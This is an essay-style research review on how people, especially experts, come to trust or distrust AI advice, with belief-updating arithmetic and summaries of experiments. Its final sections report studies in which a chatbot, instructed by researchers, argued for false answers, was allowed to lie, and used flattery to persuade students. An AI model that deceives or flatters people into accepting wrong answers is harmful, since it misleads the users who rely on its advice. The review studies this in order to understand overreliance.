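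Some of the difference between the two rows arises because stubborn players supply more of the data in the second. But even when each player is compared only with herself, the odds of rejecting the advice were about 2.6 times as high after a draw in which she had rejected it as after one in which she had followed it. The gap between the half of the players who rejected advice more often and the other half also widened as the game went on. Rejecting advice seems to make a player somewhat more likely to reject it again, even when she can see what the advice would have earned.

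Repeated experience can also lead people to prefer the wrong adviser. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* reports five studies with 1,351 people. In most of them, participants chose between gambles with unknown odds while human and algorithmic advisers disagreed about which to take. Participants learned to prefer whichever adviser recommended the option that was better most of the time, even if it was worse on average, and this often overturned their initial preference for a human or an algorithm. Suppose an option earns a dollar more than the alternative nine times in ten and twenty dollars less the tenth time. An adviser who always recommends it will usually look right but cost the person an average of $1.10 per choice. A professional who judges a system by how often it is right could make the same mistake if the system's rare errors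 do a lot of harm.

None of these algorithms argued for its answer, which leaves open what a good record does to someone who could also read the reasons.

### How a system can improve without its critics noticing

The students in the share-price experiment saw how much they would have earned by always using the computer, and the rock-paper-scissors players could work out how they would have done by following the advice they rejected. Experts at work rarely get this kind of feedback. A doctor who ignores a recommendation sees only how the patient does under the treatment she chose.

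*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind (2025)* describes a model of a judge who becomes less responsive to an algorithm as its observed error rate rises. The model does not hold when the judge doesn't see the outcome before her next decision, or when her decision determines which outcomes can be seen. For example, if she detains a defendant whom the algorithm rated as safe to release, nobody will know whether he would have come back for trial.

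An expert who has stopped consulting a system altogether learns even less. Her opinion stays where it was on the day she gave up, whatever happens to the system afterwards. A standard formula for learning from successes and failures makes this easier to see. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *The Belief Update Gate*, use it as a benchmark for how people should update their estimate of an AI system's accuracy:

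estimated accuracy = (S × starting estimate + successes) / (S + successes + failures)

Here S is the strength of the person's starting opinion, measured in cases. Someone with an S of 10 holds her opinion as firmly as if she had already seen ten cases.

Suppose the hospital pharmacist expects her software to be right 80% of the time, with an S of 10. She checks its first five recommendations and finds two right and three wrong, so her estimate drops to (8 + 2)/15, or 67%. She decides this isn't good enough and stops looking at its recommendations. A year later, an upgrade makes the software right 98% of the time. Seeing ten right answers in a row would bring her estimate back to 80%, but it stays at 67% for as long as she ignores the software.

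The audit then finds that 196 of 200 recent recommendations were right, and her estimate jumps to (10 + 196)/215, or 96%. She has followed the formula throughout and treated the evidence reasonably. The change is sudden because she had stopped checking and then received a lot of evidence at once. If she had kept checking, her estimate would have risen over the same range in small steps, and she would have seen some of the software's mistakes.

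A clinician who still notices when the software's dose differs from hers can learn from the difference only if she later finds out which dose was right. If she assumes hers was, she will count every disagreement as the software's mistake, even when the mistake was hers. Suppose she is right in 90% of cases and the software in 98%, their errors are independent, and they never reach the same wrong dose. They will agree in about 88% of cases, so the software will seem to her to err about twelve times in a hundred when it actually errs twice. If the software improves on the cases she gets wrong, she will not see the improvement, because she will still count its correct doses as errors.

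This way of getting stuck follows from the arithmetic, but the experiments above did not test it, since their participants kept seeing results. Gill and colleagues cite a related field study of store managers who kept their initial attitude towards an algorithm even after it had produced good outcomes. If the managers saw those outcomes, some people must get stuck because they are slow to use feedback, not only because they lack it.

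### Whether trust moves gradually or in jumps

In the share-price experiment, students' average use of the computer rose smoothly, quickly at first and then more slowly. But the average would have risen just as much if about a quarter of the students had switched from never using the computer to always using it, each at a different time.

There is better evidence for sudden drops in trust than for sudden rises. In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) showed 364 people online a series of 14 images that an AI system had labelled. Participants imagined they were either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children. Most saw the system wrongly flag one harmless image as dangerous, while a comparison group saw no error. The researchers varied whether the error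 was severe or mild and whether it came first, last or at a random point. Afterwards, everyone rated their trust in the system from 1 to 5.

Trust was lowest, averaging 2.72, among people who saw a severe error on the last image after thirteen correct answers in a row. It averaged 3.35 among people who saw a mild error there instead. In the military scenario, trust was 0.85 points lower among people who saw a severe final error than among those who saw no error. One participant said, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

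Early errors did less damage to participants' opinions of the system, at least when the stakes were low, and some participants said their opinion had recovered as correct answers accumulated. The last error may have hurt most because people give extra weight to recent events, or because they had no chance to see the system give correct answers afterwards. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because each person rated the system only once, at the end.

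The other details call for some caution. In the social media scenario, a severe final error lowered trust by 0.55 points, but Freel and colleagues found no significant differences between individual conditions. With only about 23 people in each of the 16 conditions, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The combined effect of timing and severity also weakened, and was no longer statistically significant, when the researchers left out the people who had seen no error. Participants only rated their trust and never had to decide whether to follow the system.

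Clinicians can also lose trust abruptly. The nurses and physicians judging fictional patients did so when the first wrong recommendation followed four right ones. Evidently, a short run of good advice does not stop people from noticing an error they can recognise. These experiments do not show how people respond to an error they cannot recognise and nobody points out, which is the kind that matters most once an expert has come to rely on a system.

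Biswas and colleagues come closest to observing individual changes of opinion as they happen. They reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people used an AI system for grammar, travel planning and questions about images, with ten trials of each. On every trial, participants saw the system's answer, decided whether to use it and learned whether it was correct. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the system was to be correct in future.

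In 67% of the 7,200 trials, the reported belief did not change. Earlier analysis of the same data had found that people adjusted their beliefs on average by about half as much as the formula above would recommend (a slope of 0.494, where 1 would match the formula). That average came largely from combining many reports that did not change with fewer that changed by about the recommended amount. When Biswas and colleagues looked only at the reports that changed, the slope rose to 0.949.

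The researchers warn against taking the second figure as proof that people learn almost perfectly whenever they learn at all. Selecting only the reports that moved necessarily raises the slope, because it excludes the cases with no response. A flat report is also ambiguous. A participant whose opinion falls from 70% to 68% may leave the slider at 70 because the difference seems too small to report, or because she is tired of being asked. Her belief may be changing gradually while her reports stay flat and then jump.

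Participants revised their estimates mainly when a result surprised them, and the further the result was from what they expected, the more likely they were to revise. Someone who already expects the system to be right is surprised more by its errors than by its correct answers, so someone who expects it to fail should be surprised more by its successes. This suggests that a good record can weaken an expert's blanket distrust as long as she keeps watching the results, and that her distrust is most likely to last if she does not.

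Among the reports that changed, a correct answer left the participant's estimate about 19 points higher than a wrong answer would have, for the same starting belief. This is a moderate effect, and it would take several changes of that size to move someone from distrust to near-certainty. Participants changed their estimates slightly more often in the first three trials of each task (36% or 37% of reports) than later (around 29% to 33%), which fits the idea that opinions settle early.

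Some people never changed their estimates. They had seen results just as surprising as everyone else's, but their estimates were still off by an average of 29.5 points at the end, compared with 21.1 points for people who had changed theirs at least once. Neither low AI literacy scores nor a general distrust of automation explained which sequences of reports stayed flat. Some other sequences were best described by a threshold model, in which people ignore evidence until enough has built up and then respond to it. This pattern would produce a sudden conversion from ordinary experience, without an audit. However, ten trials are too few to be confident about it. When Biswas and colleagues generated artificial data from a threshold model, their method correctly identified the model only 48% of the time.

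In the best individual-level data, people hold steady for long periods and then change by moderate amounts, and nobody goes straight from ignoring a system to accepting everything it offers. But participants in these experiments received their evidence one case at a time, and no experiment gave someone with years of settled distrust a large, favourable record all at once. The arithmetic implies that belief should jump in that situation, but how far behaviour would follow is an open question. Reported beliefs and reliance can differ, as they did for the people who rated the business school model above themselves and then bet on themselves.

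### How little of this evidence comes from experts

Most of the people in these experiments had no special knowledge of the task. Dietvorst and colleagues recruited visitors to a university laboratory and online workers. The share-price and rock-paper-scissors players were students, and the participants in the image classification study were members of the public recruited online. The insulin patients had experience of dosing but were not medical professionals. The nurses and physicians were professionals, but their patients were fictional, while the store managers were making real decisions at work.

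There are practical reasons for the gap. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts? (2026)* notes that randomly showing decision-makers a higher or lower score for a real person would deliberately put some people at a disadvantage, so researchers have mostly had to choose between observational data and artificial laboratory tasks. The paper found a way around this and ran a randomised experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US college, within the kind of admissions work that the 2015 participants only simulated. But it studied how experts respond to uncertainty in an algorithm's scores, not how they respond to its successes and failures over time.

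Experts may well change their minds more slowly than students do. In the formula, a firmer starting opinion means a larger S. Two people might both think a system is right half the time, one with an S of 10 and the other, after a long career, with an S of 200. After 30 correct answers in a row, the first person's estimate rises to 88% and the second's only to 57%. Experiments with ten to fifty rounds could therefore make trust seem to change much faster than it does in a hospital or a bank. Dietvorst and colleagues mention a 1986 experiment in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a decision rule and performed worse as a result.

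Expertise could also make people more receptive to advice. The rock-paper-scissors players who had more experience with online strategy games, or thought they were good at strategy games, rejected the algorithm's advice less often, as did those who were more familiar with algorithms. These were students describing their own hobbies, so they are only loosely comparable to a senior dermatologist. But familiarity with a task may help people appreciate what a good system can do, and an expert who can spot errors without waiting for the outcome gets evidence about the system that a novice would miss. Whether that evidence makes her trust the system more or less depends on how many errors it makes.

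## The argument that distrust of a source can become acceptance of everything it says

The pharmacist's switch after the audit illustrates an argument with five premises:

1. The expert gives AI advice little weight because of what she believes about its source.
2. That belief follows the system's track record or reputation.
3. When the belief changes, she gives more weight to right and wrong advice together.
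4. By then she has no habit of checking what the advice says.
5. The wrong advice that a good system still gives looks sound.

If all five premises are true, an expert who now rejects nearly everything could come to accept nearly everything, including wrong conclusions that she knows enough to reject. Each premise is plausible, but it can still be unlikely that all five are true. If each were 80% likely and they were independent, the chance that all five are true would be about a third (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

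### Is the distrust really about the source?

Experts can have reasons for rejecting AI advice that have little to do with the system. The national security professionals discounted human advice too, and many people are reluctant to give up an answer they have already chosen. An expert may also worry about how it looks to rely on a machine. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) models a worker who chooses between her own answer and an AI system's when the two disagree. If nobody is watching, she does best by switching whenever the system's accuracy is at least as high as her confidence in her own answer. If an evaluator marks her down for relying on AI, she requires a more accurate system before she switches. Suppose she is 80% sure of her answer and the penalty matters as much to her as 10 points of accuracy. She will keep her answer until the system is 90% accurate, so she would still keep it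 after an audit that raised her estimate of the system's accuracy from 70% to 88%.

However, an employer can replace the penalty with a reward. In the same model, a worker whose evaluator rewards her for using AI will adopt its answer even when her own is more likely to be right. With a reward worth 10 points, the worker who is 80% sure would defer to a system that is only 70% accurate. Distrust that rests on social pressure can therefore disappear as quickly as distrust that rests on a belief, since a memo from management would be enough to end it. The objection is stronger for experts who discount advice because they overrate themselves.

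An expert's belief also may not follow the record. She may never see the record, or she may attribute it to easy cases. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a study of decisions in national security settings, found that people's confidence in a specific algorithm mattered less when they had little trust in AI generally. People who distrust AI, and so have the most room to change their minds, may therefore respond least to evidence about a particular system.

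Still, people do respond to an AI's track record when they can see it. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that students who learned the right answer after each conversation followed helpful chatbots more often than unhelpful ones (67% against 21%). An expert who gets neither feedback nor an audit will probably stay distrustful, which is a different problem from uncritical acceptance.

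### Acceptance can rise gradually

The most serious objection is that an expert can accept a system's advice in some cases and reject it in others. Under the cutoff rule in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, she should defer first on the answers she is least sure of. Suppose her cases fall into four equal groups, in which she is right 65%, 75%, 85% and 95% of the time, and she knows which group each case belongs to. If the system is 70% accurate, she defers only in the first group. At 80% she defers in the first two groups, and at 90% in the first three.

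Her acceptance therefore rises one group at a time, and she keeps her own answers longest where she has the best reason to. She can adjust more finely by using the system's confidence in each case. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) describes a switch-point, the level of AI confidence at which the person and the system are equally likely to be right about a case. The person should adopt the system's answer only when its confidence is above that level. A less accurate system can therefore lead to better decisions if its confidence better separates its right answers from its wrong ones. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025), a philosophy paper, makes the related argument that people should weigh an AI system's output together with the rest of their evidence.

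According to *Transparent systems, opaque results*, research on diagnostic automation shows that people also tend to depend on a system more as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants, so their dependence falls further and further short of the best level.

This is good evidence that acceptance doesn't have to be sudden, but weaker evidence that it will be selective. An expert who defers to the system in the group where she is right 85% of the time accepts all of its advice there, right or wrong. A single piece of news can also raise her estimate of the system past several cutoffs at once. The audit raised the pharmacist's estimate of her software from 67% to 96%, and the same change would take an expert with these four groups from deferring in one of them to deferring in all four.

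Experiments suggest that people who accept more advice are often no better at telling right advice from wrong. The dermatologists who trusted their system more accepted more of both its right and its wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, people received advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Some saw only its overall answer, while others also saw separate advice for each kind of input, an explanation, or both. They were scored on "appropriate reliance", which means following right advice and overriding wrong advice, so someone who accepted everything without reading it would have scored 75%. Scores rose from 61.8% with the overall answer alone to 66.9% with both additions. The groups differed in how often they followed the system, but not in how well they told its right advice from its wrong advice.

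That experiment changed how the system presented its advice, not how good its record was, so it supports the third premise only by analogy. A better record might still prompt an expert to read more closely.

### Experts have knowledge they can start to use

The pharmacist spent six years working out every dose herself. She still has the knowledge to judge the software's reasons, though she never needed to use it that way because she had already decided not to believe them. On this view, she can begin checking those reasons once she changes her mind, and she is better prepared to do so than a colleague who has relied on the software since training.

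Sperber and colleagues offer some support for this. They argue that understanding a statement is enough to expose a contradiction, in which case an expert might not need a separate habit of checking. They also argue that people look mainly for reasons that support their own side but examine other people's arguments carefully, which should help an expert whose software disagrees with her.

But none of this happens unless she reads the reasons. Sperber and colleagues mention experiments in which vervet and rhesus monkeys did not act on alarm calls from an individual that had raised a series of false alarms. They think the simplest explanation is that the monkeys treated the calls as noise, rather than understanding the message and rejecting it. A pharmacist who closes the window treats the AI's advice in much the same way. An expert who reads AI arguments to refute them, however, gets regular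 practice at finding faults, though she probably finds them in sound arguments too. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for people who ignore AI advice, but much less so for people who argue with it.

A good record also gives her less reason to start checking. Automation researchers call it *complacency* when people monitor a system too little and miss its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that complacency is more likely with highly reliable systems, especially when they give no explanation, and that it affects experts as well as novices. In one experiment it cites, people noticed more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

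An experiment by Jones and colleagues found no evidence that distrust keeps people alert to content. In it, 123 undergraduates discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot that argued for an assigned answer. For some students, the chatbot was wrong in each of the first four conversations, and they found this out every time. The researchers expected these students to examine the fifth argument more closely, so that a true conclusion would have a larger advantage over a false one than it did among students whose chatbot had always been right. Measured by the change in students' confidence, that advantage was instead significantly smaller, by 28 points. It did not differ significantly between the groups when measured by whether students adopted the chatbot's answer.

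Students whose chatbot had been right half the time did better by the first measure than students whose chatbot had always been wrong. The advantage of true conclusions over false ones was 37 points larger in the first group. Jones and colleagues had predicted this because people who know an adviser is always wrong can use that fact instead of thinking about the question. They advise caution because true arguments had no advantage overall. Four conversations also provide far less experience than a career. But the result fits the idea that people who make one judgment about everything a source says, even a deserved one, use it instead of examining what the source says.

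### Yamagishi on distrust and gullibility

The social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi made the bolder claim that distrusting other people leaves us worse at judging whom to trust. In *Trust and Social Intelligence*, Yamagishi (2011) describes asking hundreds of Japanese students about two proverbs. One is to regard everyone as a thief, and the other is that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the social world. Of the students, 66% thought that people who believed the first proverb were smarter.

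Yamagishi, unlike the students, thought that distrust makes people more gullible. Distrustful people avoid dealings that might go wrong, so they get little practice at telling honest people from dishonest ones. When they do take a risk, they are easier to fool, and the bad experiences confirm their distrust. If experts who distrust AI are caught in the same cycle, they will be poor judges of its advice when they begin to accept it.

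The early evidence was encouraging for Yamagishi. Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998), in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, had people read stories about someone choosing between a trustworthy and an untrustworthy act, and predict the choice. With no other information, trusting people made more hopeful predictions than distrustful people. After learning something bad about the person, trusting people lowered their predictions more, though their predictions had also started higher. Yamagishi, Kikuchi and Kosugi (1999), in *Trust, Gullibility, and Social Intelligence*, found that trusting people were also better at predicting what others would do in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray.

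In *Not Pollyannas* (2010), Carter and Weber extended the idea to lies. They showed 29 people videos of eight simulated job interviews. In half of them, the candidate told several substantial lies. More trusting people caught more of the liars (a correlation of 0.54), though distrustful people were just as confident in their judgments. But when Carter and Weber asked 46 business students to choose a manager to screen out dishonest applicants, 39 picked the distrustful one.

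Carter and Weber's explanation also fits experts who ignore AI advice. Someone who believes a liar tends to find out, often painfully, but disbelieving an honest person brings no such clear feedback. The pharmacist similarly learns little from rejecting a correct dose.

Later research has given the theory less support. Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, asked 107 students to guess which members of their group had given at least half of 500 yen to a common pot. Trusting students guessed better, but the correlation was only 0.22, and the average student was right just 55% of the time. Levine, Markowitz and colleagues (2024), in *A Registered Conceptual Replication and Extension of Carter and Weber (2010)*, did not reproduce the result about lies. Two accounts of this replication agree that trusting people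 were no more accurate, but differ on whether they were generally readier to believe people. FORRT's *Not Pollyannas*, an entry in a database of replications, records that they were not, while Bertram, Lalot and colleagues (2025), in *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?*, report that they were. In Bertram and colleagues' own three studies, with 679 people, trust had no significant relationship with how often people judged statements to be true.

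However, *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy* reports that trusting people were worse at judging one set of psychopathic traits from short clips, although the paper describes part of its evidence as "tepid". Trusting people also tend to score higher on intelligence tests, as *Generalized Trust and Intelligence in the United States* discusses, so intelligence could make people both more trusting and better at judging others.

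Making people distrustful does not seem to help them detect lies either. In two small experiments with 93 and 54 participants, *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection* found that people made distrustful rated truth-tellers as more deceitful than liars.

The closest match to the pharmacist comes from critics of Yamagishi's work. In *Trust as an adaptive strategy* (2005), Hayashi and Yosano argued that the trust scale in the 1998 experiments was unsuitable, and they ran two experiments and a mail survey with a different one. Distrustful people reacted strongly to good news about a person and quickly became inclined to trust that person. Hayashi and Yosano see this as the counterpart of trusting people's strong reaction to bad news, and as a reasonable strategy because it lets distrustful people take opportunities they would otherwise miss. People in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues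 behaved similarly, revising their opinion of an AI system mainly when a result surprised them.

This does not show that experts who distrust AI are bad at judging it. The link between trust and accuracy is weak at best, and it concerns trust in people generally. A dermatologist may trust other people readily and still ignore her software. Yamagishi's cycle also ends in renewed distrust, because people usually notice when they are cheated. An expert who has come to accept a very accurate system's advice will encounter few errors and may not recognise them, so she has much less reason to become distrustful again.

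### Would the remaining errors look sound?

AI systems can make glaring mistakes, and experts are well placed to catch them. Sperber and colleagues point out that some claims are unbelievable no matter who makes them. Even a fully convinced pharmacist would probably stop at a dose of 4,000 milligrams when she expected 20.

People catch obvious errors, so the harm comes from plausible ones. Berger and colleagues provide some evidence of how plausible these errors are. When a person was right and the AI system was wrong, an independent second person settled the disagreement and rejected the system's answer only 47% of the time. More than half of the time, then, the same case misled both the second person and the system. The two people answered the question separately, and neither was given an argument for the system's answer. A persuasive argument can make this worse. After four helpful conversations,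 the chatbot used by Jones and colleagues persuaded students to accept a false answer 96% of the time, though this result comes from only 24 students, who had been unsure to begin with.

### A model of the switch

Simple arithmetic shows what an expert gains and loses by switching. Suppose she answers questions with two options and is right with probability q = 0.8. The system is right with probability p, and its errors are independent of hers. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds in favour of the system are:

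odds = p(1 − q) / [q(1 − p)]

The odds are even when p equals q. If she judges advice only by its source and wants as many right answers as possible, she should reject everything from a system less accurate than she is and accept everything from a more accurate one. With a 79% accurate system, she rejects all the advice and gets 80% of her answers right. With an 81% accurate system, she accepts all of it and gets 81% right. Her behaviour reverses completely, but her accuracy rises by only one percentage point, because in every 1,000 cases she corrects 162 mistakes and gives up 152 right answers.

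At p = 0.9, the two of them are both right in 720 cases out of 1,000 and both wrong in 20. The system alone is right in 180, and the expert alone in 80, so the odds favour the system by 2.25 to 1. Her results depend on what she does with those 260 disagreements:

| What she accepts when they disagree | Mistakes corrected | Right answers given up | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 80% |
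| 34% of right advice and 20% of wrong, the average in Berger and colleagues | 61 | 16 | 84.5% |
| Everything | 180 | 80 | 90% |
| Only arguments that pass a good check | 162 | 24 | 93.8% |

Accepting everything is clearly better than accepting nothing, and better than how people usually behave. It does harm in the 80 cases where she had the right answer and gave it up. In the last row, she checks the system's reasons and accepts 90% of the right arguments and 30% of the wrong ones. This check cuts the 80 lost answers to 24 and raises her accuracy by 3.8 points over accepting everything.

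Now suppose the system writes so fluently that 80% of its wrong arguments pass her check. Of the arguments that fail, 18 are right (10% of 180) and 16 are wrong (20% of 80). Even when she finds fault with its reasoning, the system is still slightly more likely to be right than she is, so she does best to accept its answer. Checking the arguments no longer changes any of her decisions.

This assumption matches the earlier signal detection estimate for people with average discernment, so it is not extreme. In the same kind of estimate, even the physicians and nurses fell well short of the good check.

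Even the good check loses its value if the system becomes accurate enough. The next table compares an expert who judges only by the source with one who also uses the good check whenever it improves her decisions. The figures for right answers given up are per 1,000 cases.

| System's accuracy | Source only: accuracy | Source only: right answers given up | With the check: accuracy | With the check: right answers given up |
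|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 0 | 80% | 0 |
| 70% | 80% | 0 | 85.4% | 72 |
| 81% | 81% | 152 | 90.0% | 46 |
| 90% | 90% | 80 | 93.8% | 24 |
| 95% | 95% | 40 | 95.9% | 12 |
| 98% | 98% | 16 | 98% | 16 |

If the system's accuracy is below about 57.1%, she should reject even the arguments that pass her check. Above about 96.6%, a failed check no longer justifies rejecting the system's answer. At 98%, about 20 right arguments and 11 wrong ones fail the check in every 1,000 cases, so an expert who rejected them all would lose more than she gained. Above the upper threshold, someone who reads every argument conscientiously therefore behaves just like someone who never reads any. The fourth premise isn't needed, because she could keep checking every argument without protecting anybody.

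A more precise check remains useful with more accurate systems. If she wrongly failed only 5% of right arguments instead of 10%, the upper limit would rise from 96.6% to 98.2% accuracy. Avoiding false alarms therefore matters most when the system is very accurate. The limit also rises if the system's errors are more harmful than hers. If each does five times as much harm, and she still wrongly fails 10% of right arguments, a failed check justifies rejection until the system is about 99.3% accurate.

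An expert who never reads the system's reasons can still use her confidence as a partial check. Suppose her cases fall into the four groups described earlier, and she keeps her own answer only where she is right 95% of the time. A 90% accurate system then brings her to 91.3%, a modest gain, and she gives up 56 right answers instead of 80.

The model's least realistic assumption is that errors are independent, since the same cases often mislead both people and machines. Shared errors would not change the switch at p = q, because they never appear as disagreements. But if the expert and the system were both wrong in 60 cases per 1,000 at p = 0.9, instead of 20, wholesale acceptance would lose 40 of the expert's right answers instead of 80, and the good check would add only 1.4 points of accuracy instead of 3.8. In the 60 shared errors, the system's argument supports what she already believes,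 so no disagreement prompts her to read it.

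## What happens when a trusted adviser argues for a wrong answer

The harm from accepting AI advice wholesale depends on how often wrong arguments persuade people, and on whether a good track record makes those arguments more persuasive. Jones and colleagues studied both questions in four experiments, published in November 2026, in which a chatbot built up a track record and then argued against the participant.

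The 30 questions covered physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and each had two possible answers. They were hard enough that students in a trial run did no better overall than they would have by guessing. In one question, a person in a canoe floating in a swimming pool takes a rock out of the canoe and puts it in the water. Does the water level go up or down? It goes down, because a rock in a floating canoe displaces its weight in water, while a sunken rock displaces only its volume. Only 19% of the students got this right.

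Participants answered all the questions and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They then discussed five of the questions with the chatbot, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend and allowed it to lie. They warned participants that the chatbot might not always be correct and told them to think critically. In the first four conversations, the chatbot agreed with the participant's original answer twice and disagreed twice. In the fifth, it always disagreed.

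### A record matters only if people know about it

In the first experiment, 123 students learned the right answer after each conversation. The table shows how often they adopted the chatbot's answer when it contradicted their own.

| Chatbot's record in the first four conversations | First conversation | Fourth conversation | Fifth conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 80% | 95% | 95% |
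| Right half the time | 77% | 54% | 80% |
| Always wrong | 56% | 35% | 61% |

The chatbot that was always right won more often as its record grew, and the other two won less often. But it already won much more often than the always-wrong chatbot in the first conversation, when neither had a record, so some of the later gap may exist because true answers are easier to defend than false ones. The fifth conversation gives a fairer comparison, because each chatbot defended the true answer with some students and the false answer with others. In that conversation, the chatbot that had always been right won 95% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong won 61%.

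The two worse chatbots did better in the fifth conversation than in the fourth because Jones and colleagues chose the questions differently. The student had felt sure about the first four questions, with an average confidence of 91, but unsure about the fifth, with an average of 21.

Someone that unsure might change her answer anyway. The researchers put the chance of this at 40%, but students switched to the always-wrong chatbot's answer 61% of the time, so it still had an effect. The students had seen it fail four times out of four and rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Most still relied on it even though they had largely stopped trusting it. A student who took its record seriously would have chosen the answer it argued against.

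The second experiment repeated the first with 128 students who never learned the right answers. This time the chatbot's record made almost no difference. It won the fifth conversation 90% of the time after a perfect record, 88% after a mixed one and 89% after being wrong in all four earlier conversations.

These students noticed some of the errors. In the first conversation, they adopted the chatbot's answer 88% of the time when it was true and 54% of the time when it was false. At the end, they estimated that the always-right chatbot had made fewer mistakes than the others. But rejecting a false argument did not make them warier of the chatbot that had made it. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable. If experts behave similarly, the pharmacist could reject an occasional bad dose and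 still trust the software as much as she did after the audit.

### Arguing against what people are surest of

People who have no firm opinion are easy to persuade, so in the fifth conversation of the third experiment, the chatbot argued against the correct answer that each student had held most confidently. The average confidence in these answers was 95. The researchers randomly assigned 420 students to a chatbot that had always been right or always been wrong, with or without feedback. For about half of the students, they replaced the conversation with a hint that named an answer as correct but gave no reasons.

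| How the wrong answer was presented | After a good record | After a bad record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The gap in the first row could mean that the good record raised acceptance, that the bad record lowered it, or both. Comparing the first row with the second separates these effects, because the chatbots had the same records in both rows and the students differed only in whether they learned them. Learning of a good record raised acceptance from 38% to 67%, and learning of a bad one lowered it from 48% to 21%. With about 50 students in each group, chance would rarely produce gaps this large. This comparison is the best evidence that a known good record makes a wrong argument more persuasive, even to someone who was sure of the right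 answer.

Feedback also showed the students that they could be confident and wrong, because two of the first four answers they discussed were confident mistakes. The always-right chatbot had disagreed with them only on those two, so the students who used it had learned that when they and the chatbot disagreed, the chatbot was right.

Accepting the chatbot's answer to the fifth question was therefore not obviously foolish. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers participants gave with a confidence of 90 or more were wrong. Suppose a student initially thinks the chatbot is right 70% of the time, as firmly as if she had seen it answer ten questions. After it answers four questions correctly, her estimate rises to 79%. If she also realises that her own confident answers are right only 55% of the time, then when they disagree, the chatbot is about three times as likely as she is to be right.

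An expert's confident answers should be much more reliable than that. If hers are right 95% of the time and the same chatbot, with the same record, disagrees with her, the odds are still about 5 to 1 in her favour, so she should usually keep her answer. The experiment shows that an adviser's good record can persuade people to give up confident answers, but these students' confidence was a poor guide to the truth. It doesn't show that people who know the subject would be persuaded as easily.

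Overall, the wrong answer was accepted 42% of the time when the adviser argued for it in conversation and 17% of the time when it was given as a hint. A good record made acceptance more likely in both cases, and on the main measure Jones and colleagues found no significant difference in the size of this effect. The record and the conversation seem to have contributed separately, so a trusted source that argues fluently for a wrong answer has two advantages over an untrusted source that only states it.

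This complicates the idea that reading the reasons protects people. A pharmacist who closes the window sees only a dose, much as the students saw only a hint. A colleague who reads the reasons can find a flaw, but if she doesn't, she may be more likely to accept a wrong dose than if she had never read them.

Besides giving reasons, the chatbot could answer objections and build rapport, and the researchers had instructed it to win. Of the tactics they examined, flattery had the most consistent link with success. When the chatbot flattered the participant in its first message, its odds of winning were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. The researchers did not randomly assign flattery, so it may not have caused the wins. Still, people can accept an argument for reasons unrelated to its quality.

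### People trusted the chatbot from the start

For the fourth experiment, the researchers recruited adults online instead of students, with an average age of 37. Some discussed the questions with a newer chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-5, and others with another participant whom the researchers had asked to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone who had to decide on an answer received feedback, and the adviser was right in either all or half of the first four conversations. On the fifth question, the participant felt confident, and the adviser's answer was equally likely to be true or false.

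A perfect record helped the chatbot much more than it helped human advisers. The chatbot won the fifth conversation 90% of the time after a perfect record and 55% of the time after a mixed one. Human advisers won 51% of the time after a perfect record and 45% after a mixed one, a difference small enough to be chance.

A likely explanation for this is that the human advisers argued badly. Even when defending a true answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the chatbot. One claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Attitudes to AI probably don't explain the result, because the participants knew only that they were talking to "an advisor", and those with a human adviser were about evenly split on whether it was an AI. If poor arguments cancelled out a good record, the participants must have been paying some attention to what the advisers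 said.

People accepted the chatbot's answers so readily at first that a good record could raise acceptance only a little. In the first conversation, the chatbot won 83% of the disagreements, compared with 50% for human advisers. After a perfect record, its share rose to 90%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that people mostly start with high trust in chatbots and lose it when they see errors.

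That comparison understates the value of a good record, though, because the answer was true in most of the first conversations but only half of the last ones. The researchers also compared the last conversation after a perfect record with the first conversation in the mixed group, where true and false answers were equally likely. Acceptance was 90% after a perfect record and 74% in the mixed group's first conversation, a statistically significant difference. Another method of adjusting for the imbalance gave a weaker result that could have been chance. There is therefore strong evidence that a chatbot with a good record is more persuasive than one with a bad record, but only suggestive evidence that it is more persuasive than an unfamiliar one.

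Participants' high initial trust also limits what the experiments can show about experts who discount AI advice. The researchers did not recruit people who had long distrusted AI, and no chatbot went from a bad record to a good one. Participants who came to distrust their chatbot had no chance to change their minds again. The experiments support one part of the argument, that an adviser's known success makes its wrong arguments more persuasive, but they did not test whether long-standing distrust can collapse.

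### Do true arguments persuade better than false ones?

If false arguments were inherently less convincing than true ones, people who trusted an adviser too much would still have some protection. Jones and colleagues tested this by pooling 677 disagreements with a chatbot from all four experiments. They used only the first and last conversations, where whether the chatbot was right did not depend on its record. The chatbot won 81% of the disagreements when it defended the truth and 71% when it defended a falsehood.

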